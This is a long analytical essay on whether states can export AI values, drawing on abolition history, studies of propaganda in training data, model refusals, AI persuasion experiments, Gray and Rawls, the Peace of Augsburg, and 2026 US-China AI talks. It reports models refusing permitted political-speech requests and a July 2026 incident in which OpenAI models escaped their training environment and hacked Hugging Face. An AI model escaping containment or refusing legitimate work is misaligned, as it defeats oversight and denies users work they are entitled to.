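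However, enforcing morality abroad accounted for less than half of that 1.8%. The naval, legal and diplomatic work cost about 0.05% of national income a year. The largest losses, at a little over half a percent each, came from giving up the slave trade and from lower exports to the British West Indies. Britain would have borne much of this cost even if it had ended only its own slave trade. The case is therefore strong evidence that a state will accept large losses to live by its own moral rule, and weaker evidence that it will accept them to impose the rule on others. It does refute the claim that states never make such efforts, since Britain accepted thousands of deaths and some risk of war. But Kaufmann and Pape found no other case that clearly met their definition of costly moral action.

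They explain Britain's persistence mainly by its domestic politics. The core of the movement came from Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the established Church of England. Dissenters regarded Africans as children of God, but they also saw slavery as part of a wider corruption that included the aristocracy and the established church. They feared that God would punish England for it, and material losses seemed minor by comparison.

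Dissenters were never a majority, but after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of voters. That was more than the usual gap between the two main parties, so neither could safely ignore them. In 1841 a government fell after it proposed removing the duties that protected free-grown sugar from slave-grown competition. Kaufmann and Pape use the term "saintly logroll" for this kind of alliance, in which ordinary politicians accept the costs of a moral minority's programme in return for legitimacy or power, even though the minority may not support them on anything else.

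Kaufmann and Pape infer that concern for foreigners is almost never enough to make a society accept large sacrifices, and that campaigns that require such sacrifices are more likely when they are part of a programme of reform at home. A campaign for foreign digital minds might therefore begin with anger at domestic companies that bought those minds' labour.

### Where the comparison with digital minds fails

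Slave ships had to cross the open sea, where a navy could stop them, but the permissive state could run its digital minds inside its own territory. The strict state would have to hack, bomb or invade to reach them. Britain had little success policing slavery on land. In 1840 it appointed the abolitionist David Turnbull as consul-general in Havana to press the Cuban authorities to register slaves. After a slave revolt in 1844, the authorities cracked down on free black people, and an 1845 law forbade searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves.

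The balance of power would also be different. Britain coerced Portugal and Brazil, but it backed down when the United States objected to searches in 1841 and again in 1858. A rival with comparable AI and nuclear weapons would be at least as hard to coerce as the United States was then.

Evidence about the victims would also be weaker. Most Britons already thought slavery was wrong before the campaign began, and slaves showed by revolting that they wanted to be free. Digital minds built never to complain would give no such sign, and Forethought adds that they might even enjoy their servitude. Voters in the strict state might never be sure there was anyone to rescue. Britain could also hold other governments to treaties they had signed, but the permissive state might never have accepted that digital minds matter.

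In other respects AI could make moral enforcement easier. A cyberattack on a data centre would not expose thousands of sailors to tropical disease, as Britain's campaign against the slave trade did. British abolitionists needed decades of petitions and close elections to succeed, whereas a ruler with intent-aligned AI might need hardly anyone's cooperation. Kaufmann and Pape warned that future campaigns might come from a single powerful state in domestic upheaval, and might have aims that Western societies would not welcome. Such a state might try to free digital minds, or to destroy them because it considered their existence a sin.

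## Do AI systems already carry one state's values into another?

People already ask AI models built in other countries about politics, religion and family life. A biased model doesn't necessarily change anyone's opinion, and even if it changes opinions about a candidate or a tax, it may not change what a society thinks is right. Researchers have strong evidence that models are biased and good experimental evidence that they can change opinions, but almost no evidence yet on whether they change the values of whole societies.

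### State media in training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, and governments write some of it. State media are plentiful and usually free, so they are easy to collect, while many independent newspapers charge readers or, like the *New York Times*, sue AI companies for using their articles. A state that controls its press also suppresses criticism, so the remaining text favours it even more.

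*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this process in six studies, five of them about China. The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese articles, mostly newspaper articles that followed government scripts, with the rest from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million such documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

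AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had memorised the same material. They gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta, extra training on Chinese documents. Almost 80% of the time, a version trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered Chinese-language questions more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did. Training on unscripted state news or ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles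 answered that China was a democracy.

The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine human raters compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but only about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. When the researchers used an AI judge instead, the gap was wider for larger models. They found the same pattern with questions that users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

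The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where governments restrict the press, models tended to describe them more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. But the Llama experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, which makes it a plausible explanation for the pattern in commercial models. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional, though governments now have a reason to seek it.

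The effect is strongest in the language of the state that produced the text, so it mostly reaches people who can already read that state's media. It also spreads to related writing systems. Training Llama on articles in simplified Chinese characters shifted its answers in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and, to a lesser extent, in Japanese and Korean. A Taiwanese student who asks an American model in Chinese about Beijing is therefore more likely than an American asking in English to get an answer shaped partly by Beijing's press.

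### Speech restrictions that apply abroad

A model can also carry a country's prohibitions abroad. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models, most of them American, by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. The Board asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones.

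Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined the Board's request for a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board sent its requests from Australia, which protects such criticism. The model in effect applied Thailand's rules on how people may speak about its king to a user in another country.

Refusals varied widely between models. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training text, later training to make models cautious, or deliberate restrictions. The reasons that models gave for refusing don't establish the cause, because a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable.

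When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that people should support the freer governments than the restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, but often because of the danger to the protester, so a model can enforce a censor's rule without expressing the censor's values.

### Chinese models used abroad

China requires developers to test a model's political answers before releasing it to the public. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions on a 2,000-question test, and it may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. Companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a developer risks little by making its model too cautious about anything that resembles a sensitive topic.

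That caution also affects answers about other countries. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Slovak think tank CEIAS (2026) asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the Chinese Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development. Whether a model gave such an answer depended much more on the topic than on the country. Questions about human rights or political opposition often produced them, while questions about food rarely did unless they concerned Taiwan.

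The table shows how often material about China displaced much or all of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

These figures are approximate because CEIAS asked each question only once per language, used another AI model to score the answers, and accessed the models through an intermediary whose hosts may add their own instructions. Many of the answers would also make poor propaganda, because someone who asks about Estonia and receives a paragraph about the Chinese Communist Party will probably notice.

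A subtler slant is harder to spot, especially in a product that carries another company's name. In *Guided Intelligence*, a report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues looked for such slant in Chinese models and in foreign companies' products built on them. The Japanese company Abeja, which has received government grants to develop AI, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model presented China's denials alongside the allegations. In one answer it said it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims built on a DeepSeek model, gave balanced information about Taiwan's history, but when the researchers added a stray apostrophe to the question, it claimed that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

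Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found none completely free of Chinese official messaging. That standard is strict, because one slanted answer is enough to fail it. They examined answers by hand and did not estimate how often ordinary users would see such messaging.

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, counted something narrower, how often models refuse or hedge on politically sensitive questions. They put 300 such questions from a Chinese compliance test to 25 open-weight models and searched the answers for evasive phrases such as "I cannot answer". Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of the questions, and Meta's Llama models on 5.8%. The four Japanese models built on Qwen averaged 11.7%, but two of them never refused or hedged, while the other two did so on 11% and 35.7% of questions.

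The method searches for evasive phrases, so it misses slant in models that answer readily. It would not catch the reply from one of the Japanese models that Taiwan was "an inseparable part of China". The method can also count ordinary caution as censorship. One question asked how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, which a developer in any country might train a model to refuse. One of the Llama models refused 21.3% of the questions.

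### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese models have become a common starting point for developers abroad. Ito and Takaguchi counted 440 million downloads of Alibaba's models by 4 August 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Around that time, Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama in total downloads, according to Colville and colleagues. Developers also share adapted versions of existing models on the site, and 39% of the new ones in the first half of 2025 were based on Qwen. In a survey of 292 European AI users from the same period, 87% said they were willing to use Chinese models.

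However, downloads are a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. A company may download the same model many times, or serve a million customers from a single download. Ito and Takaguchi found 19 Japanese models built on Chinese ones, with only 133,504 downloads in total. Many Chinese licences let a company build on a model without naming it, so some people use Chinese models without knowing it. Downloads also don't measure the reach of American chatbots, which most people use through a website or an app.

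A model's country of origin is also an imperfect guide to its values. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models' everyday moral views lean American, so a Malaysian company that adopts a Chinese model may import that leaning along with Beijing's position on Taiwan.

### When the importing government sets the values

Some exported AI promotes the values of the country that imports it. When Colville and colleagues asked NurAI in English how Malaysia and Indonesia treat gay people, it emphasised their suffering. In Malay and Indonesian, it urged gay people to "turn towards Allah" and reform themselves. The researchers also tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. It described Emirati abuses in prisons in Yemen when answering in English, but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. Models that Indian companies had built on DeepSeek refused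 to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

In these cases, a Chinese model gave other governments or companies a cheap way to promote local rules. A liberal state might object to this as strongly as to Chinese propaganda. But these cases don't show that Malaysians or Emiratis were adopting Chinese values.

Ito and Takaguchi cite a 2023 study by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that autocracies and weak democracies facing unrest tend to import surveillance AI from China. This suggests that these governments buy the technology because they already want to control their citizens, not because China persuaded them to. The purchase can still change a country's politics. If cameras can identify everyone at a demonstration, people may stop demonstrating even though their views have not changed. Political arrangements that permit mass surveillance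 can then spread from state to state without anyone changing their mind about whether it is right.

### Can AI change people's opinions?

Studies of slant do not show whether users believe what they read. Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 measured changes in opinion directly, using models that researchers had instructed to persuade.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people 15.9 points,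 or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

Models persuaded best when they supplied many factual claims. Instructing them to use facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o got the facts-and-evidence instruction, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive settings, models made false or misleading claims about 30% of the time, compared with an average of 16%.

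The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, and this did not make it more persuasive. If so, a government that wanted to persuade foreigners would not need to lie to them, although a model trained for maximum effect might still make false claims.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran the second set of experiments, which concerned elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually does. About a third of the effect remained after a month. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims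 than models that supported left-leaning ones.

Scientific American reported larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. In Massachusetts, discussions of a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by more than ten points. This effect may have been larger because Americans had firmer views about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics. If so, opinions about digital minds may be even easier to move, since few people have thought much about them.

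Later work supports the main finding. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found that they changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. But calls to action were associated with larger shifts in opinion, while explicit sources and numbers were not, so the number of facts a model supplies may not be the whole reason it persuades.

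The effects could be much smaller outside an experiment. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted. A covert campaign would hide its purpose, which might make it more effective, but it would first have to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants, doubt that many people would choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot.

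The cost of a persuasive model is a smaller obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight Llama model generate several replies and trained a second model to pick the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A government could do the same in secret, without depending on a developer that might refuse or report it. It would still need to get people in the rival state to talk to the model.

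### From opinions to values

These experiments do not show that the slant in ordinary answers has similar effects. A model answering questions about homework or a news story usually isn't arguing for a position. It might change opinions less in each conversation but do so every day for years. Researchers do not yet know whether these small changes would accumulate, fade, or cancel out as people encountered other views.

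A lasting change of opinion may also leave a person's values unchanged. For example, a chatbot may persuade a voter to support a tax by convincing her that it will pay for hospitals, which she already valued. The British experiments may have produced many changes of this kind, since supplying information worked best. Models that reframed issues in terms of people's moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

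To detect a change in a society's values, researchers would have to spend several years following similar groups of people who used differently slanted models, and ask them basic moral questions, such as how far children should obey their parents or whether euthanasia can be justified. They would also have to separate the models' influence from people's tendency to choose a model they already agree with. Chatbots have been popular only since late 2022, so even a large effect might not be visible yet.

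Differences between countries in the World Values Survey grew while foreign films, television and websites were spreading around the world, which suggests caution about assuming that foreign AI systems will change a country's values. But older media may be a poor guide because, unlike a film, a chatbot can answer objections.

A state's official answers to value questions could change well before its people's values do. If officials use a foreign model to draft a rule on digital minds, they may copy its assumptions without noticing. A foreign model that shifts voters by two or three points could also decide a close election and bring in a government with different answers. States therefore have reason to worry about a rival's AI even if it never changes most citizens' values.

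### Defences against foreign influence

Developers could remove state propaganda from training data. Blocking official websites would miss most of it, because only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to propaganda came from known government or news sites. The rest had copied its wording, so developers would need to recognise the text itself. They would also have to decide which government writing to remove. Models appear to learn about vaccination schedules from official sources too, and removing all government text would make them less useful.

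Audits are comparatively easy. An auditor can ask a model the same question in two languages, or request the same flyer about two leaders, and compare the results. A difference between languages does not show which answer is fair, since the English answer may also be slanted. The flyer test is easier to interpret, because a model that will mock one head of state but not another is plainly applying different rules. The Oversight Board also wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer. Companies can tell users this only when they know the cause, and they may not notice a restriction that a model has absorbed from its training text.

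Two of the four Japanese models never refused, which suggests that retraining an open-weight model can remove at least some of its slant. But all four had received extra training on Japanese text, so Ito and Takaguchi could not explain the difference between them. NurAI's response to a misplaced apostrophe suggests that retraining can leave the old behaviour in place for unusual questions. The EU's AI Act may discourage thorough retraining. Colville and colleagues point out that it places heavier legal duties on a company that substantially retrains a model than on one that merely deploys it. They propose requiring companies to name the model their product is built on and giving developers public computing power for retraining.

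Giving a model access to outside sources can also help. Without internet access, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed the Chinese government's line on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. Moonshot's web-connected version gave balanced answers on both, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch. But it began answering some questions about Xinjiang and then replaced its answers with refusals, so whoever runs the service can still decide what users see.

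A state could avoid foreign models by building its own, but this is expensive, and a model labeled domestic may still be built on a foreign one. Some of the models that Japanese government projects registered as "domestic base models" were built on Chinese ones. A model developed entirely at home would reduce a foreign government's influence over citizens, but it could increase their own government's influence.

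Governments can also warn people that a foreign model is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had first read a short message saying it was biased against their side. Such warnings might therefore be an easy way to weaken foreign propaganda. But in this experiment ChatGPT was correcting errors, so the warning helped people keep false beliefs. A government could use the same method to stop its citizens from trusting an accurate foreign model.

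## Can states coexist without resolving the disagreement?

Two governments with conflicting answers may have to coexist for a very long time. The strict state will go on objecting to the permissive state's data centres, and each country's software will go on reaching the other's citizens. Philosophers disagree about how much moral agreement the two states would need to stay at peace. Some think a modus vivendi, an arrangement each side accepts because it beats the alternatives, is enough. Others think peace will last only if they reach an overlapping consensus, in which each side supports common rules for moral reasons of its own.

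### Gray's case for a modus vivendi

The British philosopher John Gray defended modus vivendi in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He argued that liberals have understood toleration in two ways. Locke and Kant hoped that people who tolerated one another would gradually agree on the best way to live. Gray preferred the view he found in Hobbes and Hume, that toleration lets people live together in peace even if they never agree.

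Gray's argument starts from value pluralism, an idea he took from Isaiah Berlin. Good things can conflict, so no person or society can have all of them. For example, nobody can fully combine the pride of a Homeric warrior with the humility of a Christian saint. He thought that reason often can't rank such goods, so there are many good ways of life and no single best one. He denied that this was relativism, because he thought some evils, such as torture, spoil any human life.

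Human enhancement is a good example. Selecting children's genes may give them longer and healthier lives, but parents who refuse to do it may keep something valuable in how they accept a child. A government that agreed with Gray could keep its ban on selection without thinking that its neighbour was wrong to allow it.

Gray concluded that people who want peace need common institutions more than common values. He expected most groups to accept such institutions because war damages almost everything people care about. But he did not rank peace above all other goods, so he has little to offer a government that thinks stopping some wrongs is worth a war.

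Gray's theory also contains more shared morality than it first appears to. He thought that any reasonably legitimate modern government must uphold the rule of law, meet basic needs, protect minorities and let citizens remove it without violence. China's government fails the last requirement. States can still keep the peace with governments they consider illegitimate, as a defender of Gray could point out, but that peace depends only on their interests.

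Pluralism is least helpful with digital minds, because the strict state thinks its neighbour's practice has victims. If the strict state is right, the practice is closer to slavery than to an unfamiliar way of life. Gray would not have asked anyone to regard slavery as one good choice among many.

### Rawls's objection

The political philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that a modus vivendi is fragile. His example was a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state keeps the treaty while it gains from doing so, but is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

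He gave sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants as a second example. Both believed a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but whichever side became dominant would have no reason to keep tolerating the other.

Rawls's test is whether a group would keep the rules after becoming much stronger. In an overlapping consensus it would, because it has its own moral reason to keep them. A Catholic might support religious freedom because God wants faith to be free, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Neither has to accept the other's reason. Two states could similarly support a ban on building digital minds that suffer. The strict state would support it for the sake of the minds, while the permissive state might support it because it thinks people who enjoy cruelty to lifelike software become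 crueller to one another.

Rawls saw some value in a modus vivendi. He suggested that people who at first tolerate each other reluctantly may come to value the arrangement once they see it work, and may adjust their doctrines to fit. Gray and Rawls could therefore recommend the same first step to rival states, though they differ over whether peace will last if the states never go further.

### Which societies Rawls would tolerate

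Rawls designed the overlapping consensus for citizens of one democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he asked which foreign societies a liberal one should tolerate. He answered that it should tolerate peoples he called "decent" as well as liberal ones. A decent people has no aggressive aims, respects basic human rights, and consults its members through some fair procedure, although it may have a state religion and no competitive elections. His example was Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that reserves high office for Muslims but lets people of other religions practise freely.

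Toleration here means that liberal governments should treat decent peoples as equals, not just leave them alone. These governments should not impose sanctions or even offer subsidies to make decent peoples liberal.

Rawls's toleration does not extend to "outlaw states", which start wars for their own advantage or violate basic human rights. His short list of those rights includes life, freedom from slavery and forced labour, some liberty of conscience, personal property and equal treatment under the law. In a footnote he imagined a society like that of the Aztecs that was harmless to its neighbours but enslaved its lower class and used some of them for human sacrifice. He thought outsiders should first try to persuade it to stop, but could intervene by force if the abuses were grave and sanctions failed.

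The case in this footnote closely resembles the dispute over digital minds. If those minds are persons, the permissive state keeps slaves, though it is harmless to its neighbours, but if they are property, it may be a decent people in Rawls's sense. The two governments can't use Rawls's theory to decide which it is, for the same reason they couldn't use Dworkin's rule.

Nuclear weapons also limit the theory. In an earlier essay, also called "The Law of Peoples" (1993), Rawls accepted that law-abiding societies could at best reach a modus vivendi with aggressive regimes. His position is close to Gray's when heavily armed rivals consider each other outlaws.

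### The Peace of Augsburg

Sixteenth-century Germany was a long test of both views. The Holy Roman Empire was a loose union of several hundred territories and cities under an elected emperor. Charles V, a Catholic, defeated the Lutheran princes in 1547 but could not make their lands Catholic again, and a revolt in 1552 forced him to retreat. In 1555 his brother Ferdinand negotiated a peace with the princes at Augsburg.

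Under this peace, each prince could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory. Lawyers later summed up the rule as *cuius regio, eius religio*, or "whose realm, his religion". Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and emigrate with their families. This protected them in an age when rulers burned heretics, although a farmer who left might lose his living.

The peace covered only those two religions. It excluded Calvinists, who were then few among the German princes, and smaller groups such as the Anabaptists. In the 1560s the ruler of the Palatinate, one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, became a Calvinist. He insisted that he still accepted the Augsburg Confession, the Lutheran statement of faith, which existed in more than one version. The Lutheran princes disliked his theology but would not help the emperor expel him, so he spent the rest of his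 reign with doubtful legal protection.

Church lands caused even more trouble. Some bishops and abbots ruled their own territories, and Ferdinand added a clause requiring any who became Protestant to give up their office and lands. The Lutherans never accepted it. To reassure them, he issued a separate declaration protecting some Lutherans who lived under Catholic bishops, but he left it out of the published peace, and Catholics later denied that it was valid. The two sides also disagreed about monasteries that Protestant princes had taken since 1552.

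The Archbishop of Cologne became a Protestant in 1582 and tried to keep his lands, which would have given Protestants four of the seven votes for emperor. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out.

### How the peace broke down

The Empire's courts could have settled many of these disputes, but Catholics and Protestants came to fight over the courts too. In 1588 Catholics objected to a Protestant sitting on the committee that reviewed the main imperial court's judgments, because he held a formerly Catholic archbishopric. The committee stopped working, and its replacement collapsed soon after 1600 in a dispute over monasteries.

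In 1607 the Catholic Duke of Bavaria occupied Donauwörth, a mostly Lutheran city where a crowd had attacked a Catholic procession, and began converting it to Catholicism. The next year Catholics at the imperial assembly demanded the return of all church land taken since 1552. Several Protestant delegations walked out. Some Protestant princes then formed a military alliance, and Catholic princes responded by forming their own.

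War began in 1618 in Bohemia, where Protestants had a separate royal guarantee of their right to worship. After officials closed one Protestant church and demolished another, rebels threw two of the king's governors out of a window in Prague Castle. The fighting spread to much of the Empire and killed perhaps a fifth of its people.

The emperor's next actions support Rawls. By 1629 Ferdinand II's armies had beaten his main opponents, and he ordered Protestants to return the church lands they had taken since 1552. He also confirmed that the peace excluded Calvinists. The Catholic side had read the peace this way for decades and enforced that reading once it had the strength to do so.

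But Gray's defenders can point out that the peace prevented a general religious war in the Empire for 63 years, while France fought eight civil wars over religion. The historian Peter Wilson argues that the war of 1618 was neither inevitable nor mainly about religion. Lutheran Saxony, for example, at first sided with the Catholic emperor. Many of the peace's failures came from gaps in its terms, which better drafting might have closed without anyone changing their faith.

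### What the settlement of 1648 changed

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war, closed several of those gaps. It gave Calvinists the same legal protection as Lutherans. In most of the Empire, it restored church property and rights of worship to what they had been on 1 January 1624. A prince who changed his religion could no longer make his subjects follow him. In the imperial assembly, Catholics and Protestants would meet separately on religious matters so that neither could outvote the other. France and Sweden guaranteed the settlement.

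The Peace of Westphalia took from German princes much of the power over religion that the Peace of Augsburg had given them, and it let foreign powers help enforce the limits. People often use "Westphalian" to mean nearly the opposite, that rulers may do as they like at home.

The new rules survived changes that would have endangered the old ones. In 1697 the ruler of Saxony became a Catholic to win the Polish crown, but Saxony remained Lutheran. The rules sometimes failed, as in 1731, when the Archbishop of Salzburg ordered about 20,000 Protestants to leave, many with only days to prepare. Still, the settlement lasted, with amendments, until the Empire ended in 1806. It began as a bargain between exhausted enemies, and later generations came to treat religious rights as ordinary law. This is roughly the path from modus vivendi to consensus that Rawls described, although it followed a catastrophic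 war and took more than a century.

### What AI would do to these conditions

Coexistence in the Empire was most stable when neither side could expect to win soon. Power usually shifted over decades and rulers could count one another's soldiers, whereas the lead in AI can shift within months and laboratories may keep their best models secret. Rivals would therefore find it hard to agree on who was ahead. One state could also outgrow all the others.

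A settlement also has to cover new cases, which Augsburg failed to do with Calvinism. Suppose two states agreed on how to treat software copied from human brains. Within a year, companies might be selling a different kind of system that also seemed to have feelings. The treaty could define digital minds by what they can experience, but there is no agreed test for that.

The fixed date of 1624 worked partly because the number of churches and monasteries doesn't grow quickly. If states froze the number of digital minds at its level on an agreed date, the permissive state would give up far more each year as its computing power grew, and so would have more reason to cheat. A limit set as a share of each country's computing power might last longer.

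Before signing a treaty, each government could ask its AI systems to find every clause that the other might later read differently. But the princes who agreed to the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 probably needed some vague wording to reach a settlement, and exposing every ambiguity might prevent a similar agreement today. If a dispute arose, the governments would also need a referee they both trusted. AI-enforced treaties might partly replace the referee, but each state would have to trust the software as much as it would a judge.

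Emigration would become less useful as a way for dissenters to escape their state's rules. A person who hates her country's rules on enhancement can leave if it lets her go, but a digital mind can't leave unless someone who controls its servers sends it. A government that scans every message could also identify people who plan to emigrate and stop the ones it wants to keep.

Finally, Rawls's path to consensus depends on people's doctrines loosening over time. Parents and priests passed on a faith imperfectly, so each generation had some room to reinterpret it. If a government used AI tutors to teach every child the same doctrine, and AI censors to catch departures from it, a modus vivendi might not develop into a consensus for as long as the government wished to prevent it.

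### Non-interference as a rule for AI

China has proposed a rule similar to the one from Augsburg. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls on states to respect one another's sovereignty and to obey local law when they supply AI abroad. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system. It also calls for AI that does not discriminate and stays under human control, but each government would interpret these principles for its own people.

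Such a rule would forbid some of the most worrying uses of AI, including covert campaigns to persuade foreign voters. It would also constrain China, since a Chinese model that answers a question about Australia with the Communist Party's positions fits poorly with a promise not to influence opinion abroad.

The main objection is that a government can use sovereignty to shield repression. A company that obeyed local law everywhere would have to help Thailand punish insults to its king. An autocrat could also call it interference when a foreign chatbot accurately described torture in his prisons. The Peace of Augsburg gave dissenters a right to leave, but the initiative has no equivalent. The initiative offers even less to the strict state, which would have to treat the fate of foreign digital minds as outside its concern.

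Diplomats have already divided over a similar principle for the internet. In *Polarizing the United Nations*, Hulvey (2023) studied UN votes and speeches on China's proposals for "cyber sovereignty", which would give governments more authority over the internet within their borders. Liberal states opposed the proposals, non-liberal states supported them, and the gap between their speeches widened over time. In an experiment with diplomats, Hulvey found that China's image put off liberal officials more than the message did. Their own countries also value sovereignty, but they had come to associate it with repression when China promoted it.

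If that result carries over to AI, liberal states might accept a non-interference rule from another sponsor, particularly if the rule also protected individuals. But China may not need their support. Hulvey notes that liberal states are a minority at the UN, where many decisions require only a majority. China is also building institutions outside the UN. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

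The United States defends sovereignty over AI differently. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that his country would reject any global scheme to control the technology. Neither government wants outsiders to regulate its AI, which gives them a possible, though thin, basis for a modus vivendi.

### The US-China talks of 2026

In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported that little further cooperation had followed. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments said they would begin an official dialogue on AI. The summit mainly produced boards to manage trade and investment, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* called a "management device" rather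 than a strategic settlement. The trade board appeared to leave out AI and other hard subjects.

AI security incidents that summer gave both governments a reason to talk. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists similar incidents with other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

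The first dialogue took place in New York in September, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump received Xi at the White House a few days later, on 24 September.

The White House then announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, named with Trump's preferred term for AI. Its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), set the next exchange for no later than November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments had confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. These were the firmest results of the year, but in *U.S. and China agree to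 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

The leaders' broader views are harder to establish. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) compares the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting with Trump's own words. According to the ministry, Trump said that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI because it concerned humanity's future. Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said publicly that AI must always remain under human control. Each government described the other as closer to its own position than the other's statements suggest.

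Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the same contrast, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

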